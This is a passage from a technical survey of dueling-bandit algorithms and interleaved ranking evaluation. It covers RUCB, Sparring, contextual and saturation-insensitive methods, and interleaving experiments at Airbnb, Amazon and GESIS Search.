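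2. Make a pool of every option whose optimistic estimate is at least 50% against all the others, and draw a champion from it. If one option was at some point alone in the pool and has stayed there since, choose it half the time. If the pool is empty, draw from all the options.
3. Choose as challenger the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion. The champion's chance against itself counts as 50%, so it faces itself only when no rival has an estimate of 50% or more.
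4. Compare the two and update the records.

Suppose A has won 60 of 100 comparisons with B by round 10,000, and α is 0.51, as in the experiments. The bonus is about 22 percentage points, which raises B's optimistic chance of beating A from 40% to 62%, so B could still be the better method. If the win rate stays the same, the bonus falls to 10 points after about 470 comparisons, and B drops out of the pool.

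The bonus grows slowly with the round number, however. By round 1,000,000 it would be about 12 points for the same 470 comparisons, and RUCB would test B again. Because RUCB never permanently eliminates an option, an unlucky early streak can't rule out the best method for good.

RUCB doesn't need the horizon in advance, which is useful because a website's owner rarely knows how many searches people will make. If the owner of a site running Interleaved Filter sets the horizon too low, the algorithm may run out of rounds before it finds a winner. If the horizon is too high, the algorithm requires more evidence than it needs.

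For fixed margins, the expected regret of RUCB is O(K² + K log T). Although 64 options make 2,016 pairs, each with its own win probability, the number of pairs affects only the K² term, which doesn't grow with T. In the long run, the algorithm mostly compares the best option with each of the others, and it never needs precise win rates for pairs of bad options.

Under this weaker assumption, however, the guarantee is much weaker than Interleaved Filter's when one rival is nearly as good as the best option and another is far worse. Option j contributes 2α(Δⱼ + 4Δₘₐₓ)/Δⱼ² to the factor that multiplies log T in the guarantee, where Δⱼ is the best option's margin over j and Δₘₐₓ is its largest margin over any option. Because Δⱼ is squared in the denominator, this contribution is very large when Δⱼ is small and Δₘₐₓ is large.

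Zoghi and colleagues tested RUCB on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search rankers, with 100 runs of up to 4.5 million comparisons each. By the end, its average regret was less than half that of SAVAGE, an earlier algorithm that also assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and RUCB's worst run had considerably less regret than SAVAGE's best. Beat the Mean's regret was still growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A busy search engine can collect that many comparisons, but the exoskeleton wearers who answered twelve questions in a row could not answer millions.

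*Advancements in Dueling Bandits* reports that RUCB settles on the winner too slowly in practice, and recommends two successors. Double Thompson Sampling, for small sets of options, replaces some of the optimistic estimates with random draws from the range of plausible win rates. MergeRUCB, for large sets, compares options within small batches, which removes the K² term.

### Sparring

Sparring, a method from Ailon and colleagues, uses ordinary bandit algorithms unchanged. One algorithm picks the left option in each comparison and another picks the right. The algorithm whose option wins receives a payoff of 1, and the other receives 0. Each then updates its averages as it would in an ordinary bandit problem.

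If the right-hand algorithm always chose A in the search example, the left-hand one would win 50% of the time with A, 40% with B and 30% with C, so it would learn to choose A too. Once both choose A, neither can win more often by switching. When a Condorcet winner exists, both choosing it is the only pair of fixed choices with this property.

Finding the best option can take time, because each algorithm's payoffs depend on what the other chooses. Suppose B beats C 95% of the time and A beats both 51% of the time. If the right-hand algorithm starts by choosing C often, the left-hand one will learn to choose B. The right-hand algorithm then wins 51% of the time with A and 50% with B, so its results only slightly favor A.

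It is hard to prove that Sparring works well because the usual proofs for algorithms such as UCB assume that an option's average payoff stays the same, whereas here it changes as the opponent learns. Ailon and colleagues conjectured that Sparring's regret is close to the combined regret of the two algorithms inside it, but they could not rule out that both might get stuck on a poor option. In 2018, *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* still listed a logarithmic regret guarantee over a finite number of rounds as an open problem.

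A proof exists if both sides use bandit algorithms designed for payoffs that can change in any way, but its limit on regret grows as √T instead of log T. Going from 10,000 rounds to 1,000,000 multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5. These algorithms also perform much worse in experiments than UCB, which has no such proof.

Ailon and colleagues ran Sparring against four other algorithms, including Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, in 16 scenarios with six options each. The scenarios included three link functions and the table of preferences from the working search engine. Averaged over 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds, Sparring had the lowest regret in every scenario. Its main advantage is that a team can reuse a bandit algorithm it already has, including one designed for a very large set of options.

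The paper introduced the other two algorithms in its experiments, Doubler and MultiSBM, and both come with proofs. Doubler keeps the left side's strategy fixed for a period while a bandit algorithm on the right learns to beat it. It then copies the right side's recent choices to the left and doubles the length of the next period. MultiSBM keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left option and uses each round's right option as the next round's left option. In the long run, its regret matches that of UCB in an ordinary bandit problem. Both proofs assume that the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in reward, which is not true in the Bradley-Terry model. Sparring beat both algorithms in the experiments, so a team has to choose between its better results and the other two's better guarantees.

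### Getting the same result twice

The algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, so two runs with different users can take different paths. A few early clicks may lead one run to test A against B and another to test A against C. The paths are especially likely to diverge when the algorithm is working well, because it then mostly compares good options, which each win close to half the time against each other. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, argue that this divergence makes the results hard to audit. When the options are responses from a language model, for example, the path determines which comparisons enter the reward model's training data.

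Deb and colleagues call an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs choose the same pair in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ. The runs share the algorithm's internal random numbers but get their answers independently. To achieve this, they adapt Beat the Mean. Their algorithms round each estimated score to a grid whose position is random but the same in both runs, so small differences between the users' answers rarely change a decision. In experiments with synthetic and language-model preferences, the share of identical runs stayed near the target, while runs of standard algorithms diverged early.

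However, the guarantees come with high limits on regret. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the limit includes a factor of K²/ρ², which is 10,000 with ten options and a 90% chance of identical runs. If strong stochastic transitivity fails, the factor becomes K⁴/ρ², or a million, and the limit also grows as γ⁸. These are upper limits, and Deb and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra factor of K².

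## Dueling bandits with contexts and very many options

Zoghi and colleagues ran their algorithms for millions of comparisons on at most 64 options. Many applications must choose among far more options with far fewer comparisons. If an exoskeleton's gait has six settings with ten possible values each, there are a million gaits and about 500 billion pairs, and the best gait differs from one wearer to the next. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers to one prompt, and many of the prompts it receives are new. An algorithm that keeps a separate win rate for each pair would have no data on most pairs.

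### A reward shared across options and contexts

To learn anything from so few comparisons, an algorithm has to assume that similar options in similar contexts have similar rewards. In the simplest version, engineers describe each action in its context by a list of d features, φ(x, a), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, a) = θ · φ(x, a)

One feature of a gait might be step length divided by the wearer's leg length. When a tall wearer compares two gaits, her answer then changes the predicted comfort of gaits she has never tried and of gaits for shorter wearers. With ten features, the learner has to estimate ten weights instead of 500 billion probabilities.

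The drawback of sharing is that a wrong assumption about the form of the reward affects every prediction. If the weighted sum makes comfort rise steadily with step length, the system will recommend the longest step the machine can take. Adding the square of the step length as a feature would fix this, but a person has to think of adding it. Kernel methods require less design by hand. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two context-action pairs are, and the method predicts the reward of a new pair mainly from the pairs most similar to it.

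In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) use a neural network instead, because they expect rewards in search and recommendation to be too complex for the simpler methods. Their guarantee requires a very wide network, and the necessary width grows with the number of rounds.

### The contextual dueling bandit

The contextual dueling bandit differs from the dueling bandit problem in one step: the learner sees a context x, such as a wearer or a search query, at the start of each round, before picking two actions, a and b, for it. Saha and Krishnamurthy credit Dudík and colleagues with formulating this version in 2015.

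The aim is to learn a policy that picks a good action in every context. When researchers assume a latent reward, they usually measure regret in units of that reward instead of in probabilities of winning. If a* is the best action in context x, one round adds

- Average regret: r(x, a*) − [r(x, a) + r(x, b)] / 2
- Weak regret: r(x, a*) − max{r(x, a), r(x, b)}

Saha and Krishnamurthy's method does not assume a latent reward, and its regret guarantee grows with the square root of the number of actions. It is therefore better suited to choosing among twenty layouts for a site with many visitors than to choosing among a million gaits, where the square root is 1,000. For linear rewards, the best guarantees depend on the number of features rather than the number of actions.

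### Who has to live with the options

A recommendation site learns from the people it serves, so each poor pair it shows gives someone bad recommendations. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, consider a site that already has an acceptable system, called the baseline, and must not do much worse while it learns. They score each item by its probability of beating the best item available, so the best item scores 50%. Suppose the baseline always scores 40% and the site tolerates a loss of 10% of that score. At every point during learning, the better items from the pairs shown so far must then average at least 36%.

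Algorithms for ordinary bandits enforce such limits by keeping a lower bound on the total reward so far. That doesn't work here, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Deb and colleagues show that one of these safety tests, applied unchanged, can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner knows the baseline's rewards exactly.

Their own test uses only reward gaps. If the data show that a pair's average reward is within 0.4 of the best, its better item scores at least 40%, wherever the zero of the reward scale lies. When a pair fails the test, the algorithm shows the baseline item next to another item chosen to make the comparison informative. Showing the baseline item twice would be equally safe but uninformative, because the answer would be random. In simulations, the algorithm stayed within the site's limit in every round,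 while versions without the test broke it early on in nearly all settings. The limit applies only to the better item in each pair, so the other one can still be bad.

Paid annotators don't have to live with the answers they compare, and labelling a terrible answer costs no more than labelling a good one. Mehta and colleagues argue that the learner should therefore be judged only by its final policy, not by its regret during learning. The learner can also choose the contexts. A team training a language model can decide which prompts its annotators see, whereas a website can't decide who visits it. When Mehta and colleagues wrote in 2023, teams typically drew these prompts at random, so some labels went to prompts where the best answer was already clear.

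A person trying out gaits in a laboratory falls between these cases. She has to walk in each gait for a few minutes, but she may use the final one for years.

Mehta and colleagues judge the final policy π by its shortfall in its worst context:

SubOpt(π) = max over x of [ r(x, a*) − r(x, π(x)) ]

where a* is again the best action in context x. A policy that picks the best action in 99 contexts and an action 2 units worse in the hundredth has an average shortfall of 0.02 but a worst-case shortfall of 2. The stricter measure makes sense if each context is a patient. For a chatbot it might direct expensive labels to prompts that almost nobody writes.

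### How AE-Borda chooses its questions

Mehta and colleagues designed an algorithm for this second setting. They called it Borda-AE in 2023 and later renamed it AE-Borda, where AE stands for active exploration. It uses the contextual Borda score, the probability that an action beats a randomly drawn action in the same context.

An action's Borda score is its win rate against random opponents. Because the opponents are random, this rate is stable, and standard regression methods can estimate it. If people's choices follow a latent reward, the action with the highest Borda score in a context also has the highest reward there.

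The algorithm starts with some random comparisons and then repeats four steps:

1. Use kernel regression to estimate the Borda score of every action in every context, together with its uncertainty. Adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimate gives an upper bound, and subtracting it gives a lower bound.
2. In each context, find the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound of any action. Pick the context where these two numbers are furthest apart.
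3. In that context, pick the action with the highest upper bound and draw its opponent at random.
4. Ask an annotator which is better.

When the budget runs out, the final policy for each context picks the action whose lower bound reached the highest value in any round. Choosing by the estimate instead would favour actions that had won a few lucky comparisons.

Suppose there are two contexts with these bounds:

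| | Highest upper bound | Highest lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second context | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first context, some action has a Borda score of at least 0.7 and none has a score above 0.8, so if learning stopped now, the policy would lose at most 0.1. In the second context it could lose 0.4, so the algorithm chooses that context for its next comparison.

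The algorithm does not simply choose whatever is most uncertain. If another action in the first context had bounds of 0.1 and 0.6, its score would be very uncertain, but there would be no reason to test it, because its upper bound is below 0.7.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case shortfall after T comparisons is at most a constant times

(L₁ / √T) · (B + Φ_T · √log(1/δ))

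Here B limits how sharply the reward and the Borda score can vary, Φ_T measures how much T observations could reveal about the reward, and L₁ converts a shortfall in Borda score into a shortfall in reward.

The guarantee covers even contexts that the algorithm never chooses, because in every round it chooses the context with the widest gap, and no other context can have a larger possible loss. That gap is at most the width of the bounds around the chosen action, and after T comparisons these widths shrink on average roughly as 1/√T. Four times as many comparisons therefore cut the guaranteed limit on the loss nearly in half.

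How soon the guarantee becomes useful depends on Φ_T. For linear rewards, Φ_T grows as d log T. For a common kernel that allows any smooth function, it grows as (log T)^(d+1), where d is now the number of dimensions describing a context and an action together. With ten dimensions and 500 comparisons, (log T)^(d+1) is more than 500 million, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

The algorithm also needs to know B in advance, and B must limit both the reward and the Borda score, a stronger assumption than is usual in such proofs. Mehta and colleagues checked this assumption on 1,000 random reward functions for each of several problem sizes. With one context dimension and one action dimension, the Borda score varied less sharply than the reward in 89% of cases, and in larger problems it always did. With no context and one action dimension, it did so in only 16% of cases.

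Their main experiment used ten random reward functions with a one-dimensional context and a one-dimensional action, and simulated the comparison results with the Bradley-Terry model. Each method started with 25 random comparisons and then chose 475 more. AE-Borda had the lowest regret in both the median context and the worst one. It beat a method that picked actions in the same way but drew contexts at random, so choosing the contexts helped. The experiment is evidence that the idea works when its assumptions roughly hold, but its contexts and actions were much simpler than prompts and answers, and no people took part.

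The random opponent is the weakest part of the design. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 5 and 4, and nearly all random strings of text are gibberish with a reward of −5. The first answer beats gibberish 99.995% of the time and the second 99.988%. Telling these rates apart at two standard errors would take about 110,000 comparisons for each answer. If annotators compared the two answers directly, they would prefer the first 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons would be enough. Mehta and colleagues recognised the problem in 2023, and their version for language models draws the opponent from a trained model instead. The problem does appear in the guarantee, but it is easy to miss because it is in the constant L₁, which would have to be at least 12,800 in this example.

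### Large gaps and the constant κ

Gibberish is an extreme case of a problem that also affects fitted rewards: comparisons give little information about large gaps, because the logistic curve is almost flat there. Researchers call this flattening saturation, and they measure its worst case with a constant:

κ = the largest value of 1 / σ′(r(a) − r(b)) over all pairs of options

Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve, so κ is the factor from the error bound for fitted rewards. It is 4 when all rewards are equal and exceeds 22,000 when they range from −5 to 5. (Some papers, including those by Verma and colleagues and Deb and colleagues, use κ for the smallest slope, which is the inverse of this number.)

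Older guarantees grew in proportion to κ or its square. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists three algorithms for linear rewards whose regret guarantees all grow as κd√T. Such a guarantee is about 5,500 times weaker when rewards range from −5 to 5 than when they are nearly equal.

The factor comes from a cautious step in the proofs. A learner estimates win probabilities, and a proof must convert errors in those probabilities into errors in reward by dividing by the slope of the curve. Near a gap of 0, an error of one percentage point in the probability becomes an error of 0.04 in the reward. Near a gap of 10, an error of a thousandth of a percentage point becomes an error of about 0.2. The older proofs applied the conversion for the largest gap to all gaps.

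But a good algorithm soon stops comparing excellent options with terrible ones and instead compares good options with each other, where the curve is steep. The caution also hurts performance in practice, because many of these algorithms use κ to set the width of their confidence bounds. When κ is in the thousands, the bounds are so wide that the algorithm keeps testing options it could have ruled out.

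### The 2026 efficiency result

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove κ from the main term of the guarantee for any class of reward functions, provided that the class contains the true reward and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps every reward function that fits the past answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then shows the pair of options with the highest value of

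r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b)

where r̂ is the best-fitting reward and ω(a, b) is the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the gap between a and b. The first two terms favour good options. The last favours pairs whose comparison would settle something, and it is zero if a and b are the same option.

For linear rewards, the average regret of GINOP grows no faster than

d√T + κd³

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound for learning from comparisons, and also the rate that a comparable algorithm achieves when it observes rewards directly. In this sense, comparisons are as efficient as direct rewards in leading order. It doesn't follow that one comparison is worth one measurement, since two methods can share a rate and still differ by a constant factor.

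If people give a thumbs-up to 99.9% of good answers, their ratings reveal little about which answer is best. Comparisons can avoid this problem. The proof relies on the fact that the best option can be compared with an equally good one, where the slope is at its maximum of 1/4. It shows that the slope at any pair is at least 1/4 minus half of the pair's average regret. A pair with an average regret of 0.1 therefore has a slope of at least 0.2, and the slope can be tiny only in rounds where the options are poor.

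The constant κ remains in the second term, κd³. Apart from logarithmic factors, this term doesn't grow with T, so it eventually becomes negligible, but that can take a very long time. With ten features and rewards from −5 to 5, κd³ is about 22 million, and d√T exceeds it only after about 5 trillion comparisons. After one million comparisons, the guarantee is weaker than the trivial bound of 10 million, which holds because no round can add more than 10 to the regret. If rewards range only from −1 to 1, κ is about 9.5 and the first term becomes the larger one after roughly 900,000 comparisons. These figures ignore the bound's other constants, which could shift them a lot in either direction.

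GINOP may do much better in practice than its guarantee. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, it had lower regret than three earlier algorithms for linear rewards and two that use neural networks. In the kernel setting, it did about as well as a 2025 algorithm by Kayal and colleagues, which had already removed the dependence on κ there. The theory is new in its generality, but for complex reward classes nobody has an efficient way to carry out the algorithm's search exactly.

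### Other work on saturation

GINOP's theory has no contexts, so the same option is best in every round. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar result with contexts. Its algorithm, SI-CDB, first picks the option that looks best under the current estimate. It then picks a second option that might be better and whose gap from the first is uncertain.

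For linear rewards between −B and B, the main term of Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is d√(BT). The exponential factor again appears only in a term that hardly depends on T, but that term grows as κ², so T must be even larger before the main term dominates. A 2025 algorithm by Di and colleagues had already dealt with saturation for linear rewards with contexts. Zhang and colleagues improve on its dependence on B and extend the result to other reward classes.

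Their analysis also explains why the second option matters even to someone who cares only about the first. Comparisons are more informative when both options are good. If the learner pairs the best action with a terrible one, the result is nearly certain, so the learner gains little from seeing it.

Both groups need to limit how often a reward function can fit all the past answers and still be badly wrong about the next pair. Bakhtiari and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to do this without κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that the main example in that proposal contains an error, because the argument requires the estimate to be accurate for every option but counts only the rounds in which it is inaccurate for the option shown. Zhang and colleagues build on the same proposal, but they need accuracy only for the pair shown, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to their proof.

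All of these results depend on the Bradley-Terry model, which is hardest to trust when the gap between two options is large. If annotators click the wrong button once in 100 comparisons, no option can win more than about 99% of the time. Win rates then level off sooner than the logistic curve predicts, so the fitted gaps are wrong. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave other models of choice to future work. Saha and Krishnamurthy's method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, but it assumes that its class of functions contains the true preference probabilities. They found evidence that existing techniques can't give an efficient algorithm with the best rate when that assumption fails.

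Another way to avoid κ is to change what counts as regret. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2026) that compares the learned policy with the best one by how well each does against a fixed third policy. Regret then depends on win probabilities, which differ little when both policies nearly always win. But this measure misses real differences when the third policy is weak. If the third policy wrote gibberish, the answers with rewards of 4 and 5 would count as almost equally good, although people who saw both would prefer the better one 73% of the time.

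## Search and recommendation

Search engines were the original example for dueling bandits because an engine records what people click but not whether they are satisfied. Clicks also depend heavily on position, with people favouring results near the top regardless of relevance. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims (2006) describe this bias as well known, propose slightly randomising how results are presented, and prove that this removes the bias under reasonable assumptions.

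Suppose results A and B are equally good, and people click the upper one 30% of the time and the lower one 10%. If the engine always shows A above B, A will look three times as good. If the engine orders them by coin flip for each search, each will be clicked 20% of the time.

Clicks are more reliable as comparisons between results than as scores for individual results. Someone who passes over the first result and clicks the second probably thought the second looked better. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) found that relative preferences inferred from clicks are accurate, both among the results of one query and across the lists people see as they reword a query.

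In 2008, Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested whether usage figures reveal the quality of a whole ranking. They used the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers, to compare rankings whose relative quality they already knew. None of the eight usage measures they examined, including how many results people clicked, how often they reworded a query and how often they abandoned the results, reliably reflected ranking quality with the traffic available. Two tests that mixed results from both rankings in one list were accurate and agreed with each other. The researchers had adapted these tests from sensory analysis, the field that led Bradley to paired comparisons.

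Usage figures are hard to interpret because a good ranking can raise or lower them. A search with no clicks may have failed, or the user may have read the answer in a result's title. Data from more searches would not show whether a rise or a fall in these figures means a better ranking.

### Merging two rankings

Interleaving is a way to run a single comparison between two rankings. Interleaved Filter is an algorithm for choosing which options to compare and, despite its name, works with any kind of comparison.

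The simplest method is balanced interleaving. The engine tosses a coin to decide which ranking goes first, then takes results alternately from the two rankings, from the top down. It skips a turn if the next result is already in the merged list.

Balanced interleaving can favour one ranking even when people click at random. Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, explain this with two rankings that differ by one insertion. Ranking A lists p, q, r, s and ranking B lists p, x, q, r. If a click counts for whichever ranking placed the result higher, q, r and s count for A, only x counts for B, and p counts for neither. Random clicks therefore give A three times as much credit as B.

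Such cases are not rare at Amazon, because a new ranking that moves one product up pushes the products below it down by one. Balanced interleaving led to the wrong conclusion in three of ten large experiments that gave credit for purchases.

Bi and colleagues correct this by dividing each ranking's credit by its share of the positions that count for either ranking. In the example, A has three of these four positions and B has one. If 20 random clicks fall evenly on the five results, A gets 12 and B gets 4. Dividing 12 by 0.75 and 4 by 0.25 gives 16 for both. The correction fixed all three wrong conclusions.

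Team-draft interleaving, from the 2008 study, avoids the bias in a different way, by building the list the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss determines which ranking goes first, and each ranking contributes its highest result not yet in the list. A click counts for the ranking that contributed the clicked result.

Airbnb, the accommodation site, uses a variant that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, illustrate with two short lists. The current ranking, C, lists a, b, c, d, e. The new one, T, lists b, c, a, f, g. The site tosses a coin once per search, and here C goes first:

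| Turn | Next available from C | Next available from T | Added to the list | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | a, b | a to C, b to T |
| 2 | c | c | c | None |
| 3 | d | f | d, f | d to C, f to T |

The traveller sees a, b, c, d, f. In the second turn, b is already in the list, so c is the next listing for both C and T, and a booking of c counts for neither ranking. If T had gone first, the list would have been b, a, c, f, d. Each pair has one listing from each ranking, and each ranking has an even chance of the higher position, so random bookings favour neither.

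Airbnb uses the same records to check that the two rankings were mixed correctly. In one experiment, the rankings differed by only 0.01% in how often they supplied the first listing of a pair. Airbnb discards any experiment that fails this check.

The method loses some information. T ranked c second and C ranked it third, so a booking of c is weak evidence for T, but neither gets credit. Zhang and colleagues argue that this loss is harmless. In a related method they validated on 30 experiments, ignoring differences of up to two positions predicted later results slightly better than ignoring differences of one, with a correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.64. The gap is too small to be strong evidence, and they had no data for a version that counted every difference.

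Probabilistic interleaving avoids this loss by drawing results at random from both rankings, with higher-ranked results more likely to come first. But it can put a poor result at the top, which a company with paying customers may not accept.

The need to store results also influences the choice of method. Amazon answers almost a third of its searches from stored results. With balanced interleaving, it has to store only two merged lists per query. The original team-draft method uses a coin toss for every two results, so it can produce up to 32 lists of ten. Airbnb's variant uses only one coin toss and therefore produces only two lists.

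### How well interleaving predicts an A/B test

Companies usually compare rankings with an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to two groups, shows each group one ranking and compares a measured outcome such as the booking rate. At Airbnb these tests take weeks because customers typically travel only twice a year and may search for several days before they book, and because most changes to a mature ranking have small effects. The company therefore uses interleaving to select promising rankings for A/B tests.

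Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 29 changes that Airbnb tested both ways. The methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, though with so few changes the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 92%. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.6, and interleaving needed about one fiftieth of the traffic.

Airbnb also tested a deliberately bad ranking that moved a random listing to the top of every list. The A/B test took weeks to show that this reduced bookings, while interleaving showed it with one day's data from a fraction of the site's visitors.

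Some of this saving comes from showing both rankings to the same people, which removes differences between groups. Most of it probably comes from getting more information from each booking. Most travellers who book would have booked with either ranking, so their bookings in an A/B test provide almost no evidence about which ranking is better. In an interleaved list, each of those bookings counts in favour of one ranking.

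The hotel site considered earlier needs about 100,000 visitors in total to distinguish a booking rate of 3.3% from one of 3.0%. If it interleaved the two rankings and 60% of bookings went to hotels from the better one, it could detect the difference with about 200 bookings, or roughly 6,000 visitors. A reduction in sample size as large as Airbnb's would require about two thirds of bookings to go to hotels from the better ranking.

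A site can't tell from a 60% share of the votes how many more bookings it would get. Bi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, estimate how interleaving results translate into A/B test results at Amazon, using 75 changes that the company tested both ways. They assume that the A/B effect is a fixed multiple of the interleaving effect, and they give more weight to precise experiments when estimating it.

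Interleaving predicted that one new ranking would lower a customer metric by 0.32% (95% interval: 0.21% to 0.43%). The A/B test found a fall of 0.15%, with an interval from a fall of 0.42% to a rise of 0.12%. The two estimates are compatible, but only the interleaving interval excludes zero, and interleaving used 1.15% as much data as the A/B test.

The multiple gives Amazon's comparisons a unit, which comparisons lack on their own. This is possible only because Amazon can also measure the metric directly.

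The 2023 study also helps explain why interleaving and A/B tests sometimes disagree. Across three metrics for each of the 75 changes, the two methods disagreed on the direction of the effect about as often as random noise would cause. Some of Airbnb's disagreements may therefore come from errors in its A/B tests.

### When the list matters as a whole

At least one disagreement between A/B and interleaving tests at Airbnb had a different cause. Engineers started from the usual order, by probability of booking, and moved some listings to serve a second goal without losing bookings. They succeeded in the A/B test, where bookings stayed level, but the new ranking lost badly in the interleaving test.

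In Airbnb's A/B test, travellers who saw only the new ranking booked about as often as those who saw only the old one. In the interleaving test, which mixed the two lists, travellers chose the old ranking's listings because they looked more attractive next to the new ranking's. Both results are correct, but the interleaving test measures which listings people choose when they see both rankings together. Airbnb will eventually show only one, so it needs to know whether people book from a single list, which the A/B test measures.

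The same problem affects any ranking whose results are meant to complement each other. A list with two flats, two houses and a hostel may suit more travellers than five similar flats. Replacing half the list with listings from another ranking can destroy that balance, and crediting each listing separately can't measure it.

Airbnb's alternative, online counterfactual evaluation, doesn't mix lists. The site runs both rankings for every search but shows each traveller only one of them throughout the experiment. When she books, the site checks where the other ranking would have placed the same listing. If the shown ranking placed it higher, the shown ranking gains

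1 − γ^max(d − α, 0)

where d is the difference in position, α is the largest difference to ignore and γ sets how quickly attention falls with position. With γ = 0.9 and α = 2, a listing that was third in the shown list and would have been tenth in the other gives a gain of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The new ranking's score is its total gain minus the old one's, averaged over travellers.

On 30 changes that Airbnb later tested in full, this score had a correlation of 0.66 with the A/B results and needed about a hundredth of the traffic. A broader score that the company uses as its main metric had a correlation of 0.65 but needed about a fifteenth of the traffic. However, both rankings can use a traveller's recent clicks, including clicks on results that only the other ranking would have shown. A ranking that makes better use of those clicks gains an unfair advantage.

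### Five recommenders for social scientists

Comparisons are also practical for services with little traffic. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (Türkmen and Hienert, 2026) tested five ways of recommending related items on GESIS Search, a German search engine for social science publications and data. One recommender matched words. Three used text embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. The last predicted the next click from eight years of users' click paths.

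They compared all ten pairs with team-draft interleaving and collected at least 1,000 clicks for each pair. The table shows how often the recommender in each row beat the one in each column. Nomic, MiniLM and mpnet are the three embedding models.

| | MiniLM | mpnet | Click paths | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic | 56.6% | 55.5% | 71.3% | 74.6% |
| MiniLM | – | 50.3% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
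| mpnet | – | – | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Click paths | – | – | – | 54.9% |

Nomic won every comparison, and all the differences were statistically significant except the one between MiniLM and mpnet. There are no cycles, so the recommenders can be ranked in a single order. Türkmen and Hienert also state that the results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, one of the assumptions behind Interleaved Filter. The measured win rates don't quite satisfy it. MiniLM beat click paths 70.7% of the time and click paths beat word matching, so MiniLM should have beaten word matching at least 70.7% of the time, but it did so only 69.2% of the time. Two other sets of three recommenders also fall short. No shortfall exceeds 1.5 percentage points, which is well within the noise, so the data are consistent with the assumption but don't confirm it.

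The order also differs between publications and research datasets. Click paths beat word matching 68% of the time for publications, but word matching won 59% of the time for datasets. Türkmen and Hienert suggest that people looking for data often have a particular dataset in mind, so exact words help. A site that chose one recommender for everything based on the overall result would serve some of its users less well than it could. Even so, Nomic beat word matching for datasets too, by 58% to 42%.

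The whole test took about 23 weeks, with around 500 clicks a week. Comparisons between weak recommenders took longer to reach 1,000 clicks, apparently because people ignored the recommendations. The win rates don't show this, but an absolute measure such as clicks per page view would.

### What bookings and clicks leave out

Shopping and travel sites can measure their usual goal directly. Airbnb counts bookings, and Zhang and colleagues treat its A/B tests as the ground truth for judging interleaving. Interleaved comparisons save the company time and traffic, but a site with enough visitors and time could measure the reward without them.

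Revenue is measurable too, but comparisons suit it less well. If one ranking gets two bookings worth €50 each and the other gets one worth €500, the first wins the comparison even though the second earns five times as much. The formula Amazon uses allows each booking to be weighted by its price. But a few expensive bookings can then decide the result, and Zhang and colleagues find it hard to construct an interleaving measure of revenue with a clear meaning.

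The case for comparisons is stronger in search, where the goal is a satisfied user and the eight usage measures failed. But interleaving still depends on clicks. Tossing a coin removes the advantage of a higher position but not the appeal of sensational titles, so a ranking that promotes them can win an interleaving test. Türkmen and Hienert acknowledge that clicks on their site may reflect curiosity or accidents, and recommend adding signals such as how long people stay on a page. These signals are also ambiguous, since a long visit can mean interest or confusion.

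This doubt remains despite the 2008 result, which shows that interleaving can put rankings in the right order in cases where researchers already know that order. A ranking optimised for clicks over many months may differ from its predecessor in ways that those rankings did not differ from each other.

None of these experiments measures whether people are glad, months later, that they used the service. A company could count return visits, but Airbnb's customers travel so rarely that it would have to wait months for them, and some people return to a site they dislike because they don't know of a better one.

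Asking people directly might work better for films, songs and articles than for hotels, because people get through them faster. Someone who watched two recommended films last week can say which one she was happier to have seen. Her answer would be based on the films themselves, while her clicks are based on their titles and pictures. The service still wouldn't learn whether she would rather have spent both evenings doing something else.

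### Dueling bandits in production

Airbnb, Amazon and GESIS Search all use interleaving to compare chosen pairs of rankers. A dueling-bandit algorithm would instead use each result to decide which pair to show next, and would gradually stop showing the losers. The published accounts of these three systems do not mention using one. Other companies may run such an algorithm without publishing it, so this is weak evidence about the industry.

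In their 2023 paper, Bi and colleagues give three reasons why Amazon chose a different approach. Regret is hard to express in business terms. The algorithms work in many rounds, so a company would need to automate its experiments, keep shifting traffic between them and prevent what customers saw in one round from affecting the next. Amazon also wants several good candidates to develop further or put through an A/B test, whereas the algorithms are designed to find a single winner.

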